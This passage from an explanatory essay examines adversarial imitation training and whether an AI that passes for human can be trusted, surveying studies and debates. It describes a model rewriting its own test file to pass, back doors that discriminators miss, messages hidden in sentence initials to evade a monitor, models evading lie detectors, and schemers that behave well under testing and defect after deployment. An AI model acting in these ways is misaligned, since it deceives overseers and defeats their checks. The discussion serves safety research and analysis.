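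In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the pool helped consistently but modestly. They trained two student models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, three times each with the pool and three times each without it. Three other language models then rated the students' answers on four sets of test prompts, on a scale where 50 means as good as a reference answer. The pool raised the average score across the four sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. Students trained with the pool scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but Ma and colleagues caution that these are not independent tests, because they share prompts and reference answers.

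They also measured how often the discriminator scored GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's newest answer. Over 748 updates, this accuracy fell below one half six times in the run without the pool and once in the run with it. At those points the discriminator scored the student's answers higher than GPT-5-Chat's more than half the time, so its reward was probably a poor guide. The figures come from one run of each kind and reflect changes in the student as well as in the discriminator, so they don't prove that the discriminator itself became steadier.

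### Stability and trust

The reference answers in both sets of experiments came from GPT-5-Chat, not from people, so the results show how training behaves but not whether the same methods would teach a model to act like a careful person. Success was measured by ratings of chatbot answers, mostly by other language models, and no one checked for rare or hidden misconduct.

Although training was stable, the discriminator could still usually tell the students' answers from GPT-5-Chat's. Averaged over Ma and colleagues' run with the pool, it correctly picked out GPT-5-Chat's answer about 90 per cent of the time. The students improved because the discriminator could detect differences and reward the students for removing them.

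Training could also settle while the generator does serious harm. If every small patch the generator writes contains a back door that the discriminator cannot detect, training can still settle at 80 per cent A, with back doors in four-fifths of the generator's bug fixes. A larger pool of old outputs would not help, since the discriminator can't distinguish the old back doors from safe code either. Retraining can keep a discriminator's scores up to date, but it removes a blind spot only if the discriminator can learn to tell the bad outputs from the good ones.

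One advantage of freezing a discriminator is that developers can test it thoroughly, knowing that its answers to the same inputs will not change. A co-trained discriminator changes at every step, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Its developers would have to test it repeatedly during training or find grounds to trust the process that updates it. Penalising the generator for departing from its original behaviour might keep its outputs within the range on which developers tested a frozen discriminator, but it would also limit how much the generator can improve.

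Training against a detector sometimes works and sometimes fails. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that including a lie detector in a language model's training could produce either an honest model or one that evaded the detector, depending on conditions such as the detector's accuracy.

### The dispute over generated faces

A disagreement about pictures of faces depended on the same difference between learning what something looks like and maximising a judge's score. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned the standard argument that advanced AI would threaten human survival. She argued in part that machine learning had captured human faces without leaving out anything important. By analogy, an AI system might learn human values accurately enough for small errors not to be disastrous.

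Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is. But he objected that asking for the most face-like thing possible produces something that doesn't look much like a human face. Others took "the most face-like thing possible" to mean the image a discriminator scores highest. Searching directly for that image tends to find strange patterns that the discriminator rates as extremely face-like, although they resemble no photograph.

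One participant in the online discussion thought Soares's phrase was confused, because it could also mean the most typical face that a generator produces. Setting all the random inputs of the image generator StyleGAN2 to zero produces roughly that face, which is an ordinary human one. Another participant replied that the most typical output is the wrong thing to examine. A language model's most probable essay may be just one word, and someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to recognise excellence. An AI system that chooses plans by their score would similarly need a score that remains reliable for the highest-ranked plans.

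Jacob Cannell defended Grace's analogy by arguing that good image generators don't work by maximising a score for how much an image looks like a face. He had in mind diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a realistic image remains. Using more computing power makes their images more realistic, not more grotesque. He suggested that an AI system could plan in the same way, generating realistic courses of action and using a discriminator to steer towards good ones.

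Cannell saw a different danger in this design than Soares did. A powerful generator with a weak discriminator might produce a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse when someone had asked for a happy person. The equivalent in planning would be a workable plan with a terrible result. He proposed to keep improving the discriminator along with the generator, and called the assumption of a fixed discriminator something of a straw man. He also found it encouraging that computers could recognise images very well long before they could generate realistic ones, which suggested to him that judging plans may be easier than making them.

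His critics replied that steering a generator with a discriminator still puts pressure on the discriminator's score. Requiring realistic outputs limits this pressure, much as the penalty does in the bug-fixing example, but it also keeps the system close to what it has already seen, which matters little for faces but much more for untried plans. They added that even a large, perfect panel of human judges could mistake a bad outcome for a good one if the system had made it look good. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* argues that a superintelligent AI would itself search for ways to achieve a goal, which a face generator does not do. It also notes that the comparison with a generator and discriminator fits older adversarial image generators directly but doesn't apply to diffusion models.

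The bug-fixing example shows that the two sides were describing different procedures. A generator that samples as people do gives A 80 per cent of the time, while one that maximises a frozen score gives it every time. Cannell was right that a generator can learn a distribution without maximising a judge's score, as likelihood training also shows. But training a generator to pass does optimise it against the judge's score, even if the finished generator samples its answers in the ordinary way.

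One participant in the discussion predicted that if a face generator kept training after its discriminator had stopped, it would begin to produce strange, inhuman images. Ye and colleagues later found something similar in text. Their co-trained version also supports Cannell's view that improving the generator and discriminator together can prevent an obvious breakdown. But for an untrusted generator, his remedy requires someone to recognise what the discriminator still gets wrong and supply examples it can learn from.

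## What a discriminator learns from human samples

A discriminator's training examples are labeled only by source, so the label on a human sample does not indicate whether the work is correct, honest or safe. Training teaches the discriminator to use any feature that separates human samples from the generator's, whether or not the feature matters. The discriminator therefore favors good conduct only if good conduct is one of those features.

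### What the label rewards

Suppose a discriminator sees equal numbers of human and generated programs. A blank line ends 60 per cent of the human programs and 20 per cent of the generated ones, while 1 per cent of the generated programs and none of the human ones contain a back door. A discriminator that checks only for the blank line can be right 70 per cent of the time, but one that checks only for back doors can be right just 50.5 per cent of the time, even if it finds them all. Training will therefore tend to teach the discriminator about blank lines first.

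The label can also reward mistakes. If people fail to fix the bug in 10 per cent of their attempts and the generator never fails, every failed fix comes from a person. The best discriminator then returns 1 for a failed fix and 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.474 for a successful one. A generator trained to pass as human would therefore learn to fail as often as people do.

### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

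A verifier can keep the generator from copying such mistakes. Damani and colleagues designed their scheme for tasks where a verifier can check part of what people want but not all of it. A bug fix may pass every test and still be of little use to a programmer if it replaces her function with code she doesn't recognise. Their reward for an output y, written in response to a prompt x, is

reward = verifier(y) × D(φ(y), x)

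The verifier returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The feature map φ determines which parts or properties of the output the discriminator receives.

Against the best discriminator, the average of D over the generated outputs is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when the features of those outputs have the same distribution as the features of the human samples. The average is 0.45 for the generator that chooses a small patch or a complete rewrite with equal probability. The generator can therefore raise its reward both by passing more often and by matching people more closely. Damani and colleagues also considered using the log-odds of D, but these are negative whenever D is below 1/2. A correct answer that didn't look human would then earn less than a wrong answer, which earns zero.

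Since only passing outputs can earn a reward, the researchers trained the discriminator on those alone. Half of its generated examples were recent, and half were chosen at random from all of training so far. They updated it only when its accuracy on the newest outputs fell below 80 per cent, so that it would not get too far ahead of the generator. For comparison, they trained other models by maximising likelihood, or by reinforcement learning with only the verifier or only the discriminator.

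The bug-fixing task used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human fix, and another 500 for testing. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its success rate rose from 50 to 65 per cent, and its edits were about as small as those in the human fixes. With the verifier alone, the model was about as accurate but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to.

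For stories, Damani and colleagues used 25,000 highly rated human responses to writing prompts on Reddit. No program can verify that a story is good, so a language model instead judged whether the generated story was better than a human one. The generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raised its win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, as judged by GPT-5.5, a different and stronger model.

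Training with the story judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but the stories were much less varied. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories, and 30 per cent were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other methods' stories. A discriminator discourages such habits by giving low scores to overused features. Likelihood training lowered the win rate, and its stories tended to lose coherence and fall into loops.

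### The puzzle with a flawed verifier

The discriminator reduced reward hacking on a number puzzle in which a model must combine three or four whole numbers to reach a target. The model receives a blank solution file and a file containing the test, and must return both. The verifier runs the test file the model returns, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 15,000 puzzles and measured its true accuracy with the original test.

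Without the discriminator, penalising the model for moving away from its likelihood-trained version didn't stop it from rewriting the test. The cheating rate stayed above 96 per cent at all three penalty strengths the researchers tried, including zero. They think the penalty failed because it works word by word, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the words of an honest one. A discriminator that judges the whole answer reduced the rate to 1 per cent. Cheating increased briefly around the thirtieth training step and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it as the generator's work.

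A commercial model, o4-mini, wrote these demonstrations rather than humans, and 10 per cent of them cheated. Suppose a discriminator can recognise only cheating. When the generator cheats in 96 per cent of its passing answers, the best such discriminator returns 0.09 for a cheating answer and 0.96 for an honest one, which strongly discourages cheating. But when the generator cheats in only 1 per cent, the scores are 0.91 and 0.48, which encourage it. In theory, the generator should settle at the demonstrators' rate of 10 per cent. The measured rate was lower, so training did not reach that balance, but the method does not guarantee a generator more honest than its demonstrators. Damani and colleagues caution that their results don't imply that the method will always prevent reward hacking.

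Multiplying the two scores also worked considerably better on the puzzle than adding them. With addition, a cheating answer kept its full point for passing the test even if the discriminator had recognised it. In bug fixing, the choice made little difference.

Careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. All three tasks had a verifier and a moderately large set of demonstrations, so the method's performance with few demonstrations or an unreliable verifier is still unknown.

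### Who chooses the features chooses the blind spots

In the story task, the discriminator compared descriptions of the stories instead of the stories themselves. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the descriptions, using at most three sentences on each of five subjects: plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short during training, and the story judge rated them lower.

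The descriptions removed this distraction, but also everything else that Gemini left out. A message hidden in the first letters of a story's sentences would not appear in its description, so the generator could put one in every story without affecting its score. The feature map is a deliberate choice of s(y), the part of an output that can affect the verdict, so whoever chooses it also determines what the generator can do unnoticed.

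The other two tasks used simpler feature maps that removed the model's written reasoning and passed on the finished work. For the number puzzle, this included the test file, so the discriminator could detect tampering directly. With only the solution file, it would have had to detect that the solution was wrong. In both tasks, the discriminator could not penalise a model for reasoning about how to deceive its overseers if the finished work looked normal.

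A discriminator's blind spots are easiest to see when it uses a few named features. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) reduced each chatbot answer to eight numbers. Two were scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five measured how much the answer dealt with each of five topics, and one was its length. The discriminator took a weighted sum of these features, their 8 squares and their 28 pairwise products, 44 terms in all, and converted it into a probability. If the generated answers have the same average as the demonstrations on all 44 terms, the discriminator can do no better than return 1/2 for every answer, however much the answers differ in other ways. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover behaviour that the features don't expose.

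In return, people can inspect the weights. When Wiliński and colleagues trained a generator against a frozen discriminator, the generator's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. They could see from the weights that the discriminator gave longer answers a higher score. By the end of training, it ranked a generated answer above a demonstration in about 92 per cent of comparisons. Refitting the discriminator during training kept the average length near 648 tokens. Ye and colleagues had earlier found a similar growth in length but had not tested its cause.

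Removing length from the features can also prevent the exploit. Frozen and refitted discriminators then gave almost equally good results, with the trained model's answers beating the original model's in about 84 per cent of decided comparisons. A discriminator without that feature can't reward length directly, but it also can't penalise answers for becoming far too long.

Despite the paper's title, its demonstrations came from the commercial models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so it shows how the choice of features affects training but not what a discriminator learns from people.

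### Whether demonstrations teach correctness

Damani and colleagues trained a bug-fixing model with the discriminator as its only source of reward. The model learned to make small edits but did not become more accurate. They concluded that style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness. The size of an edit is easy to see, but the only sign of correctness in a human fix is that the program works.

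Learning to recognise correct code would have helped the discriminator tell human fixes from generated ones. The generator initially fixed about half of the programs, so if nearly all the human fixes worked, a discriminator that could recognise a working fix would have been about 75 per cent accurate on that basis alone. The discriminator had 22,000 human examples and was as large as the generator, yet its scores did not guide the generator towards working code. A back door should be harder to learn to recognise than an ordinary bug, because it is rarer and deliberately hidden.

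Other designs have done better without a verifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trained a critic that receives two answers to the same question, one from an expert and one from the generator. The critic reasons in words before it decides which is the expert's, and it may declare a tie. In the paper's first experiments, the critic saw only one answer at a time. It had nothing to compare a good answer with, and its verdicts became close to random guesses as the generator improved.

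The method beat the best alternative without a verifier by 13.7 percentage points on a puzzle that combines four numbers to make 24, and performed almost as well as training with a verifier. Its advantage was 8.2 points on harder mathematics. For poems, its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher.

This is compatible with the bug-fixing result because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that a discriminator can learn about correctness if it can reason and has an expert answer beside the one it is judging. In mathematics, a final result that differs from the expert's is an obvious sign that something is wrong. A difference between two programs is not an obvious sign of a back door, because they can differ in many places and both be safe.

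Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels instead. They argued that labelling all expert reasoning positive and all generated reasoning negative teaches a discriminator about style. Their positive examples therefore included generated solutions that reached the expert's final answer. Their negative examples were generated solutions that reached a different answer and expert solutions to which they had added errors. Since each class contained both expert and generated writing, style no longer revealed the label.

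On school mathematics problems with human demonstrations, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 per cent after this training and 70.1 per cent after likelihood training. The best version of the method beat likelihood training in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that matching final answers is a weak signal, since a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Their labels roughly indicate whether a solution is right, rather than whether a person wrote it, and the expert's answer partly serves as a verifier.

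### A reward from 500 pictures

In image generation, a discriminator can learn a useful general preference from a few hundred samples. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, trained a reward model called GAN-RM to distinguish 500 chosen images from a generator's ordinary output. They built it on a network that already recognised the content of pictures, so it only had to learn from the 500 images what set them apart.

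The reward model then scored newly generated images. Liu and colleagues added the highest-scoring ones to its positive examples, giving lower-ranked images lower labels, and added lower-scoring ones to the negative examples. Next, they had the generator produce ten images for each prompt and trained it on 20,000 pairs to favor the best of the ten over the worst. They repeated the process for up to three rounds, retraining the reward model each time.

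GAN-RM had mixed results against a method trained on a million human judgments between pairs of images. One measure was the Fréchet inception distance, which estimates how far a set of generated images is from a reference set, so lower is better. For the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM reduced the distance from 72.1 to 63.6, and the other method reduced it to 68.2. This comparison favours GAN-RM because the reference images came from the same collection as its 500 targets. On the newer SDXL, GAN-RM again had the lower distance, but the other method did better on all three measures of human preference.

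Fourteen volunteers compared images for 50 prompts and preferred the trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 74.4 per cent of cases. In a similar experiment with 500 video clips, a general quality score rose from 80.4 to 81.4.

Liu and colleagues also trained for safety, with 15,690 safe images as positive examples. The measured probability of inappropriate content fell from 42 to 18 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 51 to 17 per cent for SDXL. But the images matched their prompts less well, and their distance from the reference set grew. The reward model received the image without the prompt, so it could not penalise a harmless image that didn't match its prompt.

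Liu and colleagues call the chosen images representative of what users prefer. They don't claim that people made the images, and none of these labels meant "human". The quality images came from JourneyDB, a collection for research on generated pictures. A discriminator learns to reward resemblance to the chosen set, and they warn that their method may work less well if that set is poor.

### What people get wrong and never show

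Genuine human samples still contain errors, lies and occasional sabotage. A generator that matches them perfectly will do these things as often as the people did. It may also do much more work than any one person, so even a very rare kind of sabotage could turn up repeatedly. Christiano assumes that Hugh, a single trusted person, is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but we can't assume the same of everyone who has posted code online.

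People also do the same task in different ways. In theory the generator should reproduce the whole mixture, but according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), adversarial imitation handles this variety badly. The imitator may average several strategies into behaviour that no expert would show. For example, if half the drivers in the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, an imitator that averages the two paths would steer into the obstacle.

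Dangerous situations are rare in most collections of human samples. If one programming job in 100,000 offers a chance to steal valuable data, a collection of 22,000 jobs has only about a 20 per cent chance of including one. Without such a job, the discriminator has no example of how a decent person behaves when theft would be easy, and its verdict depends on how it generalises from ordinary work.

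People cannot produce samples for tasks beyond human ability without AI help. If no person could have written a proof y, then h(y) is zero and the best discriminator returns 0 for it. A discriminator that judges the full content of an output therefore penalises the generator for surpassing people, however good the result is.

A feature map can remove this penalty. If the discriminator receives only the size of an edit, a fix that no human would have found can pass if it is small. But the discriminator then does not receive the content of the fix, which is where a back door would be. Developers who want better work than people can do therefore need another way to check whatever they hide from the discriminator.

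### Machine-written text among the human samples

The label may also be false, because much recent text online is not purely human. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use to train language models. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

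Counting the pages a detector flags would be misleading, because detectors miss some machine-written text and flag some human text. To correct for these errors, Visokay and colleagues estimated the miss rate from texts of known origin, and the false-alarm rate largely from pages archived before 2022, when very little text on the web was machine-written.

The share was 32.8 per cent for pages only in English and 17.0 per cent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 per cent on .com sites but about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov sites. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9 per cent.

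These figures count pages, including those that a person wrote and a model only revised, but they give an idea of how contamination could hide the differences that the discriminator is supposed to find. Suppose that 24 per cent of the supposedly human samples are machine-written, and that a certain fault appears in 10 per cent of machine-written texts but never in human ones. The fault then appears in 2.4 per cent of the samples. The best discriminator would return 0 for any text with the fault if it were trained on clean samples. With these samples, it returns 0.19 if the generator shows the fault 10 per cent of the time, and the generator can stop reducing the fault once its own rate falls to 2.4 per cent.

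Developers could use a detector to remove machine-written samples, but a detector is itself a discriminator. Any machine-written text it misses stays in the collection labelled as human, so a discriminator trained on the collection learns to miss similar text. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15 per cent of the machine-written text in languages other than English. Detectors can also harm writers by flagging human work as machine-written. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers have not reached a conclusion.

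### Choosing and collecting better samples

Defenders of adversarial training can answer that developers are free to choose the demonstrators instead of using whatever text they find. Samples from a few careful programmers would contain fewer errors and less sabotage than a public collection, and if the programmers shared habits, there would also be less averaging of different strategies. Experts can also check individual samples. One of the collections that Fanconi and colleagues used was machine-written medical reasoning that doctors had checked for quality.

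To select careful work, someone has to recognise it, and a convenient measure may select for something else. Reddit scores favour stories that readers like, which is reasonable for fiction, but a similar score for advice or code might favour confident answers over correct ones. Selection also can't remove sabotage that the selectors don't notice.

Developers can also commission samples for situations missing from the human data. They could give trusted programmers realistic tasks in which stealing data would be easy, and record what the programmers do. Such tasks can be far more common in training than in practice without distorting the comparison, because the person and the generator respond to the same prompt and the discriminator judges each response in that context. Christiano's occasional checks would produce similar samples from real use. But people who suspect a test may behave better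 than usual. That would be harmless if the samples were meant to show good conduct, but it would make them a poor guide to how people typically behave.

The number of human samples needed depends on what the discriminator has to learn from them. Wiliński and colleagues found that with 500 demonstrations, their method raised a model's win rate from 57.9 per cent after likelihood training to 65.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues used 500 images to improve the general look of generated pictures. Both results concern broad qualities that appear in almost every sample. Training a model to behave well in a thousand different dangerous situations would probably require examples from many of them.

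Contamination is the easiest problem to remedy, because developers can use text whose origin is known. Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply a machine-written share of only about 2 per cent for December 2021, and much of that may be detector error. Archived pages from before 2022 are therefore nearly free of contamination, although they can't show how people handle newer software or events. For recent work, developers can record people as they write. A reliable record shows that the label "a person made this" is true, but not whether the person was careful or honest.

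## Whether a system that passes for human can be trusted

Suppose the human samples come from careful, honest people and the discriminator misses nothing in the outputs it judges. A pass could still mean any of three things:

1. **Match on tested inputs:** the system's outputs match a person's on the inputs used in the test.
2. **Match on all inputs:** they would match on every input the system could receive, including those it will meet only in use.
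3. **Human-like process:** the system arrives at its outputs in roughly the way a person does.

A discriminator that judges outputs provides evidence only that the system matches a human on the inputs tested. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) calls a machine "behaviorally aligned" if it behaves indistinguishably from a human, and describes a Moral Turing Test that applies this standard to moral behaviour. The definition covers everything the machine does, but the original Turing test was a conversation of a few minutes.

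### The argument from perfect imitation

Roko's forum post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, written around the end of 2024, starts from a much stricter test. It assumes that for any person there could be a machine whose outputs no detector can statistically distinguish from that person's. The detector may combine people and computers, using up to 10³⁰ computing operations in total. It compares many copies of the person with many copies of the machine over about a year, in ordinary states such as sleepy, distracted or slightly drunk. Roko thinks such machines are possible because the brain is a kind of computer, and another computer could carry out the same calculation.

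He calls an AI system aligned if it leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as continued human government. His proof replaces people one at a time:

1. Make the most accurate possible AI copy of everyone on Earth.
2. Replace one powerful person, such as the American president, with the copy.
3. If the world then turned out detectably differently, the rest of the world would have served as a detector that told the copy from the person. The assumption rules this out.
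4. Repeat the step until copies hold every position of power. The outcomes are still the same.

Nobody would have to lose their job, since the copies could make the decisions and machines could carry them out. A second version of the proof starts with the best possible team of up to 10 billion people for achieving some goal, and its conclusion is that AI could do equally well.

The third step needs a very large detector. By a common rough estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight billion people perform about 2.5 × 10³² in a year, which is over Roko's limit. Roko conceded that using the whole world as a detector was overkill, but thought that checking each copy's interactions with its surroundings would work almost as well.

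Small differences can also add up. If each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most ε, n replacements can change it by as much as nε. For 1,000 officials and an ε of 0.0001, the total change is at most 0.1. To guarantee the same limit for eight billion people, ε would have to be about one in 80 billion, which no practical test could confirm. One commenter compared this to a sandpile, where each added grain seems harmless until the pile collapses. Roko replied that a group of copies would behave as the original group of people would, which is correct if the copies are exact.

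Another commenter objected that human governments are themselves prone to dictatorship, corruption and aggression. Roko answered that his scheme would at least give people as good an outcome as they would have had without AI.

Roko's conclusion requires a match on all inputs, including those that reach someone commanding an army. But the proof assumes this match and doesn't show how to establish it. He acknowledged that building and validating the copies might need a different, more practical method.

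### The bank teller and the con artist

One critic of the post argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise it was being tested, behave as the testers wanted whatever its real aims, and pursue those aims once it saw signs that the test was over. Roko replied that such a system would have failed the strong test, because it would not have acted as the person would in all circumstances.

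The critic answered that a test is something people do before it matters. Suppose a bank tests applicants for trustworthiness, and a teller who passes later steals everything he can reach. Saying that he has now failed the test doesn't help the bank. The critic then imagined the bank advertising the job at a local college and on a private forum for con artists who are excellent actors.

If honest applicants pass 90 per cent of the time and con artists always pass, the bank learns almost nothing about an applicant's honesty from a pass. Con artists make up 1.1 per cent of those who pass when they are 1 per cent of applicants, and 91 per cent when they are 90 per cent of applicants. The bank would do better to change who applies by advertising elsewhere. The equivalent for an AI system is changing how it is trained, and the critic thought that powerful training methods might well produce a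 system that hides its abilities.

More testing will eventually reveal a rare fault, but it will not expose a system that behaves well during testing and misbehaves only after deployment. Christiano's random checks take place during real use, so they can catch such a system, but they offer little protection against a single act that ends the checks.

Roko defended his test as a mathematical criterion that, like a building's centre of mass, exists whether or not anyone has measured it. That is a fair defence of the concept, but a bank needs evidence it can obtain before hiring anyone.

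He also suggested a way to extend a match on tested inputs to all inputs. Developers could look for the smallest model that imitates the person, which would have no room for exotic behaviour such as long-term deception. He thought this was essentially why machine learning works, since the smallest model that fits the training data tends to be right about new data too. But the smallest model that passes the test might not be an imitation of a person. Krueger's worry about likelihood training applies here too, because pursuing a goal may be a simpler pattern than behaving like a human.

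### Deferring to simulated researchers

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer makes a more practical argument in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). It addresses the concern that if people can't solve a problem themselves, an AI system they train will repeat their mistakes or produce plausible research that they can't evaluate. Clymer proposes training AI agents to improve their beliefs the way good researchers do, so the trainers don't need to start with correct beliefs.

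As a baseline, developers could choose some of the most reasonable people from every ideological background and train agents to predict what those people would do. The agents would then do research and debate one another for a long time. Clymer argued that trusting the agents is at least as good as trusting the people they simulate, to the extent that the simulations are faithful.

He suggested testing the agents' ability by training them without data from after 2020, then seeing whether they could make superhuman forecasts or rediscover important research results. To reduce bias, human graders would judge work on questions they had no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. These tests could show that the agents are capable, but not that they would report honestly on a question nobody can check.

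Clymer therefore added the condition that the agents must not be "egregiously misaligned" to begin with. They should mostly do their work earnestly, as people do, and be no more inclined than the people they replace to tell others what they want to hear. This must remain true as the research becomes harder. He acknowledged that an agent whose goal was human approval could appear to seek the truth until doing so no longer earned approval, and that ruling this out would require further research.

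This condition covers most of what people would want a discriminator to establish about an untrusted generator. Clymer claims that deferring to the agents is reasonable if the condition holds. His argument isn't circular, because he doesn't claim that imitating people well proves the condition. But anyone who used the argument to trust a generator because it had passed for human would be assuming the most important part of the conclusion.

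Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the discussion of the post that developers can train a scheming model to do well on average by their measures, but it can still behave arbitrarily badly in a small number of actions. Another participant added that an agent could probably tell original research from work that people know how to grade. Preventing this would require severely restricting what the agent knows, which might make it useless as a researcher.

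Clymer argued in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* that developers may be able to detect when an agent plans to defect. For example, an agent might plan to do six-month tasks safely and then defect when asked to create its successor. He thought detecting such plans was more tractable than making agents reliable in situations very unlike their training. Evidence of such a plan concerns the process behind the outputs, so a discriminator that sees only finished work can't supply it.

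### Whether people would stay on task either

A faithful simulation would also reproduce the ways people change. One of Clymer's critics expected agents with unclear or shifting goals to drift away from what their developers wanted, even if they tried to correct one another. Clymer answered that people have the same failings, and that human societies are messy but often correct themselves. For example, governments deal with corrupt companies, and new agencies deal with problems in governments. He guessed that people would manage to make AI safe if they had a very long time. He also expected developers to make agents better behaved than most people, and observed that Anthropic's Claude seemed to care about the law more than most people.

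The critic replied that most groups of people, if asked to make AI safe, would eventually decide to do something else. Individuals do this too, as when a lawyer realises he doesn't care about being a lawyer and becomes a monk. The critic expected AI systems to change in stranger ways, because training has had far less time to make them stable than evolution has had with people. The critic thought the remark about Claude confused present behaviour with lasting goals, since a system can sincerely act like a law-abiding citizen today without having goals that will stay the same after long reflection.

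If people would drift too, simulations that drift in the same way are no worse than people, so Clymer's comparison holds despite the objection. But neither group would necessarily complete the task. Having the agents check one another also helps only if they don't all fail together, which is hard to ensure if they share the same training.

Developers can limit how much depends on whether such a system can be trusted. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* notes that developers could defer fully to AI systems on some tasks while keeping controls on others. They would then need evidence of good conduct only for the kinds of work they had handed over.

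### When human cues stop working

People rely on more than a record of good behaviour when they decide whom to trust. Most people get nervous when they lie and struggle to act normally, and others have become good at noticing. People also infer a lot from little evidence. Someone who passes a bar exam probably has many other abilities that a lawyer needs, because those abilities tend to go together in people.

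These inferences depend on a human-like process. An AI system may have no equivalent of nervousness, and it may pass the exam without the abilities that usually accompany a pass. The cues are even less informative because developers train AI systems to imitate human language and produce answers people approve of. A system can therefore learn to appear sincere whether or not what it says is true.

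Adversarial training can produce a generator whose confidence is misleading even though it hesitates exactly as often as people do. Suppose people hesitate in 30 per cent of their answers. Half of these hesitant answers are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of the confident ones, so 18.5 per cent of all their answers are wrong. A generator might err and hesitate as often as people do, but hesitate at random. A discriminator that can detect hesitation but not errors could not distinguish the generator's answers from people's. Yet 18.5 per cent of the generator's confident answers would be wrong, nearly four times the human figure, so anyone who took its confidence as a sign of accuracy would be misled.

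A discriminator that could also recognise errors would detect that the generator's hesitation was unrelated to them, and training would push the generator to hesitate where it makes errors. So hesitation stays informative only where the discriminator can already check for errors.

### Whether safe systems need to be human-like

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, questions whether AI systems need to be human-like to be safe in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system of this kind would take over the world and make it worthless by human standards.

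In a December 2025 talk on the same subject, Carlsmith accepted that AI systems may well have alien motives, which means they will behave strangely on some inputs. But those may not be the inputs that matter, and the strange behaviour may not be an attempt to seize power. He compared such systems to image classifiers, which can mistake a subtly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, yet work reasonably well on most new pictures.

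He thinks the argument for doom assumes that developers are trying to build a system they could trust with unlimited power. He points out that few people would trust a human with it either. He argues that building such a system isn't the goal, and that developers need AI systems that follow instructions safely and can help people prepare for more capable ones.

Carlsmith's standard therefore requires safe behaviour on the inputs that matter, not a match on all inputs or a human-like process. Those inputs include the first occasion when a system could really take over, which testers cannot safely rehearse. He suggested making the step from testing to use as small as possible. For example, if developers had an emulation of a human brain, they could get to know it well before giving it an important job. They should not give it a drug that increases its intelligence on the day it starts, because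 they would then be using a different mind from the one they tested.

Even this careful approach fails if the system is scheming, because it would deliberately mislead the people studying its behaviour. Carlsmith concluded that developers must rule out scheming by some other means before they can rely on experiments on how a system generalises. Clymer's condition leads to the same requirement.

A human-like process would not be enough to make a system safe either, since con artists have human minds too. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, observes that AI systems built to resemble the human brain would still need good social motives, and that nobody knows what code would produce them. Carlsmith added that people resist being shut down or brainwashed, and that an AI system's situation would be extremely abnormal for a human.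 A human-like system might react badly to safety measures that would be wrong to impose on a person.

### Evidence about new situations

The evidence on whether good conduct in training carries over to new situations is mixed. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue, one character cites a small neural network that learned a general method for a mathematical problem and then solved examples it had not seen. She takes this as a sign that training on kind behaviour could produce kindness in general. The other character replies that the problem was well posed and had a consistent solution, while it is much less clear that examples of kindness determine a single rule.

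Large language models may have an advantage because they learn from so much human writing. Carlsmith thinks this gives them human concepts, such as goodness, that later training can build on, and he noted that turning them into reasonable assistants has not been very hard. But he also discussed emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write bad code began to behave badly in other ways. One explanation is that the training shifts the model towards the kind of character who would write such code. If so, careful human samples might improve a generator's conduct well beyond the tasks they cover, and careless ones might make it worse.

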